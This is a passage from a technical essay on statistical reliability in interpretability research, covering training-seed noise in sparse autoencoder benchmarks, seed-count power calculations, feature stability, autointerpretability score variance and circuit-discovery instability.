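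Averaging several scorings of each SAE narrows the gap one can trust. With $S$ scorings per SAE, the variance of each average falls to $\sigma^2/S$, and Chanin gives the threshold as

$$|\Delta|^*_S=t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\times s\times\sqrt{2/S}.$$

The paper then incorrectly gives this as roughly $1.6s$ for three seeds and $1.0s$ for five. The correct thresholds are $2.27s$ for three seeds ($2.776\times0.816=2.27$) and $1.46s$ for five ($2.306\times0.632=1.46$). Leaving out the $\sqrt2$ gives the printed figures. On SCR top-500, where $s$ is 0.022, a gap of 0.04 between two SAEs scored three times each would pass the printed threshold of 0.035 but fail the correct one of 0.050.

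The $2S-2$ degrees of freedom also apply only if $s$ is calculated from the new scores, pooled across both SAEs. If $s$ comes from the published table, there are still only four degrees of freedom, and the threshold for five scorings is $1.76s$.

All of these thresholds account only for evaluation noise. A gap that exceeds them shows that two particular trained SAEs score differently, not that one recipe is better.

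### Retraining four similar SAEs

Chanin's second experiment did vary the training seed. It compared four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes were sampled at each training step (one, two, three or four). Chanin trained each version with three seeds and scored each of the twelve resulting SAEs at nine checkpoints after an initial warm-up, which gave 108 scores per metric.

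The analysis splits the variance of those scores into three parts: differences between the four versions' averages, differences between training seeds of the same version, and differences between checkpoints of the same run. Each checkpoint has only one score, so the analysis can't separate evaluation noise from these differences.

| Metric | Share from version | Share from checkpoint | Share from training seed |
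|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

Chanin treats a version share above 0.20 as reliable evidence of a real difference, and only seven of the 34 metrics exceeded that threshold. Four of the seven are basic properties of the SAE, such as reconstruction error and the fraction of features that are ever active. The other three are sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five features, and the overall RAVEL score.

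This short list may still be slightly too long. The 0.20 threshold comes from simulating 108 independent random scores, for which the version share exceeds 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. The real scores are not independent, since nine come from each training run and a run that scores high at one checkpoint is likely to score high at the next. Treating them as independent is called pseudoreplication. If a metric depended only on the training seed, its version share would exceed 0.20 more than half the time. The usual remedy is an F-test that compares the variation between versions with the variation between training runs. For sae-probes with one feature, the ratio is about $3\times0.27/0.08\approx10$, which gives a p-value below 0.01. For RAVEL, it is about $3\times0.25/0.26\approx2.9$, with a p-value of about 0.1, so the RAVEL result is not clear evidence that the versions differ.

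On nine metrics, including SCR top-10, TPP top-10 and sparse probing with one feature, a different version scored best with each of the three seeds. Someone who trained each version once and ran one of these tests would have reported a winner, and the next person might well have reported another. If the four versions were equal, the three seeds would produce three different winners 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics, so the count of nine is not extra evidence of a problem. As Chanin says, the disagreement only illustrates what a small version share means.

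Both kinds of probing test measure whether a single feature captures a concept, but the training seed accounts for 71% of the variance in the older test, which covers five datasets, and only 8% in sae-probes, which covers 113. A plausible explanation is that any one training run may happen to miss a good feature for a particular concept, and that these misses average out over many concepts. Adding datasets may therefore reduce training-seed noise as well as evaluation noise.

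The choice of checkpoint matters most when scores move during training. For a separate set of four SAEs, each trained for 1.5 billion tokens on one seed, Chanin removed each run's overall trend, then divided the spread between SAEs by the jitter between neighbouring checkpoints. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error and between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, but 1.8 for autointerpretability and about 1 for RAVEL's intended changes. When the ratio is near 1, the choice of checkpoint can decide which SAE scores higher. Some scores also drift steadily. SCR top-10 fell by 0.065 per billion tokens in one BatchTopK SAE, so two checkpoints from that run half a billion tokens apart should differ by about 0.03, roughly the minimum reliable difference for that metric. To compare SAEs fairly, researchers need to fix the length of training, or the rule for choosing a checkpoint, before looking at scores.

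### Five seeds that misled reinforcement learning researchers

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good actions, and its researchers had to confront seed noise before interpretability researchers did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, with identical settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and an averaged t-test along the curves gave $p=0.0016$. That p-value is not the error rate of a single planned test, but the result was alarming because papers at the time often averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported only their best runs.

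The tutorial *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two algorithms that perform equally well on the same task. With five seeds each, a t-test still favored the first ($p=0.031$), and a bootstrap interval for its advantage ran from 259 to 1,564 points of reward. A 5% significance level allows a false positive like this one time in twenty, so the result doesn't discredit the test. But one significant result from five seeds is weak evidence for a new method, especially if several teams are running comparisons or several settings are being tried.

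The tutorial also recommends Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that the two methods are equally variable. That assumption is doubtful for SAE recipes too, since one design may occasionally collapse while another never does.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

The number of seeds should follow from the smallest difference that matters, $\delta$, and the standard deviation between training runs, $\sigma$. With $n$ runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A test at the 5% level needs an observed gap of about 1.96 standard errors. To see one that large 80% of the time, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total. Setting $\delta=2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

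$$n=2\times2.80^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2\approx16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

Suppose an SAE's score varies between retraining runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. Detecting a true difference of 0.01 takes 16 runs of each recipe, and detecting 0.005 takes 64, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. For a difference of 0.02 the formula gives four, but a t-test would need five or six, because the formula relies on the normal distribution and slightly underestimates the number needed for such small samples.

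With three runs per method, a comparison has 80% power only if the gap is about three standard deviations or larger; with five runs, the gap must be about two or larger.

Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs took about three hours each to train on one H100 GPU, so 16 runs of each of two recipes would take about 96 hours. The SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours each, so the same design would take about 384 hours. That is expensive but possible for a small team, and a researcher who can't afford it can still report a difference with a wide interval.

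Rescoring can't make up the shortfall. If each of $m$ trained SAEs per recipe gets $r$ scorings, the variance of the difference between recipes is

$$\frac{2}{m}\left(\sigma_T^2+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{r}\right),$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_E$ that between scorings. Only $m$ shrinks the first term. Take $\sigma_T=0.010$ and $\sigma_E=0.009$. Three SAEs per recipe with five scorings each give a standard error of 0.0088. Fifteen SAEs with one scoring each give 0.0049 from the same number of scorings. Even a thousand scorings of the three SAEs would only bring the standard error down to 0.0082.

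Recent work on language models suggests that typical seed budgets are far too small. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks interpreting small accuracy differences between models finetuned to reason in Greek, and built five more training corpora in response. They then retrained one configuration on three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. Detecting their largest effect with 90% power would have required about 11 seeds per method, and detecting a smaller one about 40. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the same kind of calculation for reinforcement learning on language models, where the standard deviation between runs was about 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points requires 16 seeds per method, 3 points requires 44, and 2 points requires about 99.

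The seed may not be the main source of variation between runs. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, finetuned an agent that operates websites and repeated the training with different data samples and seeds. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. The rest came from the sample of training data and from nondeterminism, meaning that runs with the same seed and data gave different results. On the hardest task, the data sample accounted for 48%. They estimate that a typical published improvement, measured in a single run with similar variance, would have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

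It is unclear how far these numbers apply to SAEs, which are simpler to train than an agent. Still, they are a reason to estimate the $\sigma$ in the formula by repeating the whole training procedure with fresh data, since changing only the initial weights may understate it.

### Features that change with the seed

Retraining can change the explanation itself as well as its score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on identical data in identical order, varying only the initial weights. Because an SAE's features have no fixed order, they matched features between SAEs using an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if both pairings match it to the same feature and both give a cosine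 similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

By that definition, two SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Two smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42%, and with nine seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger SAEs overlapped less, and longer training raised the overlap.

Some of the unshared features looked sensible. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model's description of it predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. If a paper reports that an SAE found a concept that a rival method missed, the result may not hold for an SAE trained with a different seed.

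Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which features survive. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated, for each feature of one SAE, the share of the other 95 that contained a close match. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Their matching rule uses decoder directions only and lets two features share a partner, so these percentages are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's. Stability varied considerably with the design of the SAE:

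| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with the basic sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of the main TopK design fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

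Unstable features contributed less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable or unstable features and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. They made the unstable sets four times as large because unstable features are active less often, but removing stable features still did far more damage. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to mention word fragments or punctuation, while stable features more often corresponded to phrases and broader meanings.

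Much of the instability seems to arise because different sets of directions can describe the same activations equally well, just as any two arrows at right angles can describe every point on a sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds occupied much the same low-dimensional region of activation space, even though the individual directions differed. They then built artificial data in which some true features shared a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the features outside the plane almost perfectly on every seed, but those inside it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that this mechanism is enough to cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

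Both studies above found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compared seven designs on Pythia-160M and found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent, with an average similarity between paired features of about 0.80 for TopK. The measure may explain part of the disagreement, because Song and colleagues average similarity over all features, and their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features that matched poorly. They also tuned each design for consistency. An average of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of features are shared, and average similarity ranged from 0.51 in the rarest group of features to 0.96 in the most frequent.

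A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee reproducible features. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained TopK SAEs on a small model that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction error levelled off by the 20th pass over the data, but the similarity of features between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between seeds is within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give.

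Feature overlap and score noise are related but different. Two SAEs can contain different features and still reconstruct activations equally well, and in Chanin's panel the ranking by reconstruction error was the same on all three seeds. Song and colleagues find that two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate of average consistency. That average is taken over thousands of features, so the finding doesn't imply that two or three runs are enough to compare two recipes on a probing score.

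### When one seed is enough

When an effect is large, such as when method A scores 0.9 and method B scores 0.2, a researcher may reasonably feel that running more seeds would waste compute. This objection has some force, because with one run per method and normally distributed seed noise of known standard deviation $\sigma$, a gap of more than $2.77\sigma$ is significant at the 5% level.

But "large" has to mean large relative to $\sigma$, and one run per method isn't enough to estimate $\sigma$. A difference of 0.02 in variance explained may be reliable, since the training seed accounted for almost none of the variation in reconstruction in Chanin's panel. In one-feature sparse probing, evaluation noise alone can produce a difference larger than 0.02. In the Greek experiment, a seemingly large gap of more than 7 points came entirely from the seed. A researcher who wants to rely on one run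 per recipe needs an estimate of $\sigma$ from another source, such as several retrainings of one similar SAE that needs less compute.

Occasional failures are harder to deal with. Sahu and Pandey found that runs on their hardest task tended either to succeed or to fail, with a roughly 30% chance of failure, though the evidence for two distinct clusters was modest (ten runs, $p=0.07$). If two identical methods each fail 30% of the time, exactly one of them will fail in 42% of single-run comparisons, and the gap between them will look very large. When runs can fail this way, a large gap is therefore no assurance that one method is better.

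The evidence needed also depends on the scope of the claim. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small language model on six seeds to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. On one seed, removing four attention heads cut accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while removing four random heads from the same layer left it unchanged. Xu argues that one random draw is enough for such a control when its effect is small. That seems right for the claim that these heads matter in this model. But all six models learned the task and each used different heads, so a result from one seed, however large the effect, could not show which heads models of this kind use.

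The five comparisons introduced at the start depend on SAE training seeds to different degrees. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. The SAE results on Gemma in *MIB*, *AxBench* and *Pando* therefore rest on one training seed, however many test texts or models the researchers used. *Pando* used 720 finetuned models, which make the average over models precise but don't show how an SAE trained from another seed would have done. *SAEBench* and the Matryoshka paper share baseline SAEs, so an unlucky training run among those baselines would make the Matryoshka design look better in both comparisons.

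Seed noise could overturn some of these papers' results much more easily than others. The standard deviation between runs would have to be about 0.16 for the difference in absorption between Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs (0.05 against 0.49) to fall within ordinary noise. The gap in *AxBench* between steering by prompts and steering by SAEs is even larger. In *MIB*, SAE features scored only two points below plain neurons on Gemma-2, and another training run of the SAEs could plausibly reverse that order.

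## Variation from prompts, corpora and judging models

The evaluation noise discussed so far comes from rerunning one evaluation pipeline with a new random seed. Two research groups usually use different pipelines. They take texts from different corpora, word their prompts differently and use different language models to write and judge explanations. Any of these choices can change the score of the same interpretability method.

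### One explanation, four scores

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices affect autointerpretability scores. In all four metrics they used, one language model explains the feature and another, the judge, works from the explanation:

- In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature responds to each text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 0 is chance.
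- In detection, the judge picks out the texts that activate the feature. The score is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance. SAEBench's autointerpretability score is a close relative.
- In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some words marked and decides whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. This score is also an AUROC.
- In purity, the judge rates how clearly each text expresses the concept in the explanation. The score is high if the feature is most active on texts that clearly express it.

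The main experiments targeted roughly 250 features from each of two BatchTopK SAEs, one on Pythia-160M and one on Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Van der Ben and colleagues varied one part of the pipeline at a time, using four corpora (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code), five random draws of ten texts from each feature's 100 most activating ones, two explaining models (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini), and the original wording of each explanation plus three paraphrases.

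These experiments all used Gemini Flash as the judge, so they don't measure the effect of changing it. Earlier work cited in the paper found lower detection and fuzzing scores with a smaller judging model.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of total variance that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

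Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the features' long-run average scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the pipeline changes. An ICC near 1 means that features keep their scores relative to one another when the pipeline changes. By convention, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one below 0.50 is poor.

Suppose two pipelines, X and Y, each score four features on two draws of texts. These numbers are invented.

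| Feature | X, draw 1 | X, draw 2 | Y, draw 1 | Y, draw 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With two draws, a feature's within-feature variance is half the squared difference between its scores. For X this gives 0.08, 0, 0.08 and 0, which average 0.04. The features' average scores are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, with a variance of 0.04. Half the within-feature variance, 0.02, remains as noise in those averages. Subtracting it leaves a between-feature variance of 0.02, so the ICC is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.04), or 0.33. The same calculation for Y gives 0.74.

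Pipeline Y is better for choosing the best features, because their order never changes between draws. But its mean score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 between draws, while X's mean doesn't change. X is therefore better for comparing the average scores of two SAEs, despite its lower ICC.

These are the ICCs that van der Ben and colleagues found on Pythia-160M, with 95% confidence intervals:

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
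|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.15) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.19) |
| Draw of texts | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.18 (0.13 to 0.23) | 0.35 (0.28 to 0.41) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) |
| Explaining model | 0.57 (0.36 to 0.73) | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.85) | 0.30 (−0.13 to 0.65) | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.63) |
| Wording | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.93) | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.90) | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.50) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.75) |

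Results for Apertus were broadly similar, though its detection scores were more stable when the corpus changed (0.41, interval 0.27 to 0.53) and less stable when the draw changed (0.07, 0.01 to 0.13). Except in fuzzing, rewording an explanation had fairly little effect on the features' scores, but changing the texts scrambled them. One Pythia feature received almost the same explanation on all five draws, roughly "algebraic equations and variable assignments". Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

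The ICC can be low even when errors are small. Detection scores on a single draw had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 between features, so small changes in score were enough to reorder the features.

Changes in feature rankings matter to a researcher who picks the best features for closer study. On Pythia, the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another draw only 0.82 times as much as expected by chance (interval 0 to 1.8). Between paraphrases, the overlap was 28 times the chance level. Different corpora also produced different lists, but some of that difference is legitimate, since a feature for programming terms should score higher on code than on Wikipedia.

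### Variance shares that measure different things

A variance decomposition extends the ICC to several sources of variation at once. It treats each score as a sum of independent effects,

$$s=\mu+\text{feature}+\text{corpus}+\text{draw}+\text{explainer}+\text{wording}+\text{architecture},$$

and estimates the variance $\sigma_f^2$ of each effect. The share of source $f$ is $\sigma_f^2$ divided by the total. Van der Ben and colleagues report that the pipeline choices together had a larger share than the SAE's architecture on every metric in both models. They conclude that differences between papers may reflect pipelines instead of architectures.

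The shares of variance are less comparable than they look. For simulation on Pythia, the published shares are 38% for corpus, 50% for draw, 5% for explaining model, 4% for wording and 2% for architecture. The paper's means, standard deviations and ICCs give nearly the same values (39%, 48%, 5%, 5% and 2%), but only if the first four variances measure how much a single feature's score changes and the architecture variance measures how much the average scores of three SAEs differ. Features in different SAEs don't correspond to one another, so a per-feature variance could not be calculated for architecture.

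An average over 250 features varies far less than a single feature does, so this comparison makes architecture look unimportant. Comparing averages with averages is fairer. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the average simulation score across each experiment's conditions, calculated from the paper's means.

| What varied | Published share of variance | Standard deviation of the average score |
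|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% | 0.060 |
| Draw of texts | 50% | 0.239 |
| Explaining model | 5% | 0.009 |
| Wording | 4% | 0.017 |
| Architecture | 2% | 0.077 |

Each standard deviation is rough because it is calculated from only two to five averages. Still, by this measure, architecture matters about as much as corpus and more than the explaining model or wording. Only the choice of sampled texts clearly matters more. For detection, the published share is 60% for corpus and 1% for architecture, but the standard deviations of their averages are almost the same (0.013 and 0.012).

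### What averaging removes

Let feature $i$'s score under pipeline $c$ be $\mu+a_i+b_c+e_{ic}$, where $a_i$ belongs to the feature, $b_c$ is a shift that affects every feature alike, and $e_{ic}$ is noise specific to that feature and pipeline. The average over $n$ independently chosen features has variance

$$\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

Scoring more features shrinks the second term but does not change the shared shift $b_c$. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the second term contributes a standard error of 0.019 with 250 features and 0.009 with 1,000. *ScopeSAE* (2026) scores each SAE by GPT-4o's average rating of 100 random features, so this standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation between features.

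In the draw experiment, average simulation scores varied widely between draws, and the pattern was similar on both models. The five draws averaged 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. If the draws had been independent for each feature, chance would have moved these averages by only about 0.02, and two unrelated models would not have shown the same pattern. Perhaps each random seed selected texts at the same ranks, or in the same order, for every feature.

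The order of the texts can affect a simulation score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined an OpenAI benchmark that lists each neuron's most activating sequences first. A rule that ignored the explanation and predicted activity on the first five sequences reached a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions, although the researchers chose the rule after seeing the data.

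The shared shift also explains the negative ICCs, because the formula Van der Ben and colleagues use for draws counts a shift common to all features as within-feature variance. They interpret the negative values as rankings less consistent than chance, but subtracting each draw's average first would give an ICC of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which is still poor but not worse than chance.

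If an evaluator scores two SAEs with the same corpus, draws, prompts and models, the shift $b_c$ enters both averages and cancels in the difference. But if one paper reports 0.52 for its SAE and another reports 0.21 for a rival, the entire gap could come from the draw. Van der Ben and colleagues are therefore right to distrust comparisons of simulation and purity scores across papers. Detection averages varied much less, from 0.611 to 0.629 across the Pythia draws, which is consistent with the low evaluation noise that Chanin found in SAEBench's autointerpretability score.

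Van der Ben and colleagues compared architectures on one corpus with one selection of texts, so their results don't establish whether the order of the architectures would change under another pipeline. Comparisons within one pipeline are unreliable if changing the pipeline helps one SAE more than another, but a shift that affects all SAEs equally cancels out. To test for unequal effects, an evaluator would have to score every SAE on every corpus and selection of texts.

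Differences in which features are averaged don't cancel either. On Apertus, the same BatchTopK SAE, with the same corpus and explaining model, averaged 0.694 on detection in the corpus experiment and 0.617 in the explainer experiment. That gap is about as large as the gap between the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs in the architecture experiment (0.700 and 0.619). The experiments sampled their features separately, and nearly half the Apertus features that were active on the Pile had fewer than ten activating texts, so a different mix of rare and common features may be responsible. Two SAEs evaluated with an identical pipeline can also differ in this mix.

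*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* proposes dropping the written explanation, because scores that depend on it reflect the quality of the explaining and judging steps as well as the interpretability of the features. This would eliminate variation from the explaining model and the wording, but not from the choice of texts, which changed simulation scores much more.

### Circuits found on resampled inputs

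In circuit discovery, the evaluator averages over inputs instead of features. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one input at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was typically about half the mean, a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5. With attribution patching, the fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The exact effects vary because a connection can matter more for one sentence than for another, not because of measurement error, and the approximation adds noise to that variation.

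Averaging over 100 inputs would give a standard error of 5% of the mean if the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in this analysis, and discovery methods keep only the highest-scoring ones. When many connections have similar scores near the cut-off, even errors this small determine which of them are kept.

To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues used a bootstrap over inputs. They resampled the original dataset 100 times and ran the whole discovery procedure on each new dataset. They then compared the circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

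$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 score 14/26, or 0.54.

Across models and tasks, the index averaged 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections, so the index overstates the disagreement. Two random sets of 20 connections from GPT-2 small would almost never share even one. The index ranged from 0.33 for a task about comparing years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to 1.00 for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The 1.00 apparently comes from a circuit with a single connection, and excluding it lowers the average to 0.50.

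Circuits were more stable when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799) than in the bootstrap test. This is surprising, because new wording should disturb a circuit at least as much as resampling the same sentences. However, the circuits' errors suggest that the tests are not directly comparable. For the Mary-and-John task in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap test but on only 15% with new datasets. Some of the instability may therefore come from circuits that explained the behaviour poorly to begin with.

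Changing the settings had a larger effect than resampling. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues ran seven variants of attribution patching on the year task. One variant produced a circuit of 28 connections and another a circuit of 10, with only three connections in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The two circuits had almost equal errors, at 0.19 and 0.20. The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size, which limits it to at most 0.36. On the Mary-and-John task, two circuits shared only one connection (an index of 0.071), but this is less surprising because each disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs.

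The 330 circuits found for the year task in GPT-2 small under varied settings also overlapped considerably. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of the circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

### What unstable circuits imply for a ranking

A ranking of discovery methods can be stable even when the circuits they find are unstable. A ranking by faithfulness compares how well circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, and different circuits can do that equally well. In the bootstrap test, the coefficient of variation of the circuit error averaged 0.12, much lower than one might expect from the changes in the circuits.

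Suppose method A's circuits have an average error of 0.20 and method B's 0.24, and each error has a standard deviation of 0.024 between resampled datasets. If the methods run on separate datasets, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.034, and a gap of 0.04 could easily be chance. If both methods run on the same resampled datasets and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.011 and A's advantage is clear. The bootstrap should therefore record the difference between the methods on each dataset. The bootstrap accounts only for the choice of inputs, so a different prompt template or patching rule could still reverse the result.

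Researchers disagree about whether dissimilar circuits represent different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in a sequence, and varied how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different for common and rare tokens, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did find a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules, so the tests can detect a difference in mechanism.

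*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied more of the analysis, including the discovery objective, the patching rule and the altered inputs, and found that the resulting circuits did differ in function. Their agreement on a functional measure was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015). They were still more stable than random circuits of the same size, with an instability index of 0.27 compared with 0.42. The two findings are compatible if changing the patching rule or the altered inputs changes the question being studied, while changing token frequency does not.

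Instability matters more for a claim that a method identifies the components responsible for a behaviour. If only one circuit is correct, two circuits with little in common can't both be close to it, so stability can be one of the scores used to compare methods. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, 2026) drew four samples of 1,000 inputs per task. They found that their new scoring rule gave circuits with equal or higher overlap than the standard integrated-gradients version of attribution patching, at comparable faithfulness. They also found that GPT-2 small used almost entirely different circuits for two groups of subject–verb prompts. A method that returned the same circuit for both groups would look more stable but would be wrong about at least one of them.

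The rule for testing a finished circuit can matter more than any of this. One common rule keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, while a stricter rule keeps only the connections the method selected. Makou and colleagues found that the lenient rule raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. If two papers use different rules, the gap between their faithfulness scores is very weak evidence of which discovery method is better.

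## Pooling results from different models and settings

Interpretability papers usually test a method on several models, layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, then often reduce the results to one average per method. The confidence interval for this average is too narrow if the calculation treats related scores as independent. If the methods were run under different mixes of settings, the worse method can even have the better average.

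### Sixty scores from three models

Suppose a paper compares two SAE recipes in twenty configurations on each of three language models, giving sixty differences in score. The twenty differences from one model tend to resemble each other because they come from the same architecture and training data, so treating all sixty as independent is pseudoreplication.

The term "pseudoreplication" comes from Stuart Hurlbert's *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984), a review of 176 ecological experiments. Hurlbert found the error in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (2010), Stanley Lazic examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found the error in about 12% of its papers. Another 36% may have made it but gave too little information to tell. A typical neuroscience case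 is a study that measures many cells from a few animals. Measuring more cells gives better estimates for those animals but little information about others. In a method comparison, the language models correspond to the animals and the configurations to the cells.

The size of the problem depends on $m$, the number of scores per model, and on $\rho$, the intraclass correlation (ICC). If each score has variance $\sigma^2$, two scores from the same model have covariance $\rho\sigma^2$. The sum of one model's scores then has variance $m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, which exceeds the variance for independent scores by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

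$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With twenty scores per model and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is $1+19\times0.5=10.5$, so the sixty scores carry about as much information as $60/10.5=5.7$ independent ones. Adding configurations barely helps, because even an unlimited number from the same three models would be equivalent to only $3/0.5=6$ independent scores. A fourth model would raise that limit to eight.

Even an effective sample size of six overstates the precision, because three models give a very poor estimate of how much models vary. Treating the sixty differences as independent gives a 95% interval of about $\pm0.26\sigma$. A t-interval from the three model averages is typically about $\pm1.80\sigma$, seven times as wide. If neither recipe were better on average across models, the test that assumes independence would still give a significant result more than half the time.

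The relevant ICC is that of the differences between methods, not of the raw scores. An easy model may raise all the raw scores, but subtracting method A's score from method B's cancels this out. If B's advantage is about the same on every model, the ICC of the differences is near zero and the sixty count as almost sixty independent observations. But checking this requires several models.

The right unit of analysis also depends on the claim. A claim about only these three models doesn't have to account for variation between models, but it still has to account for variation between training runs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, for example, the many checkpoint scores for each Matryoshka version came from only three training runs.

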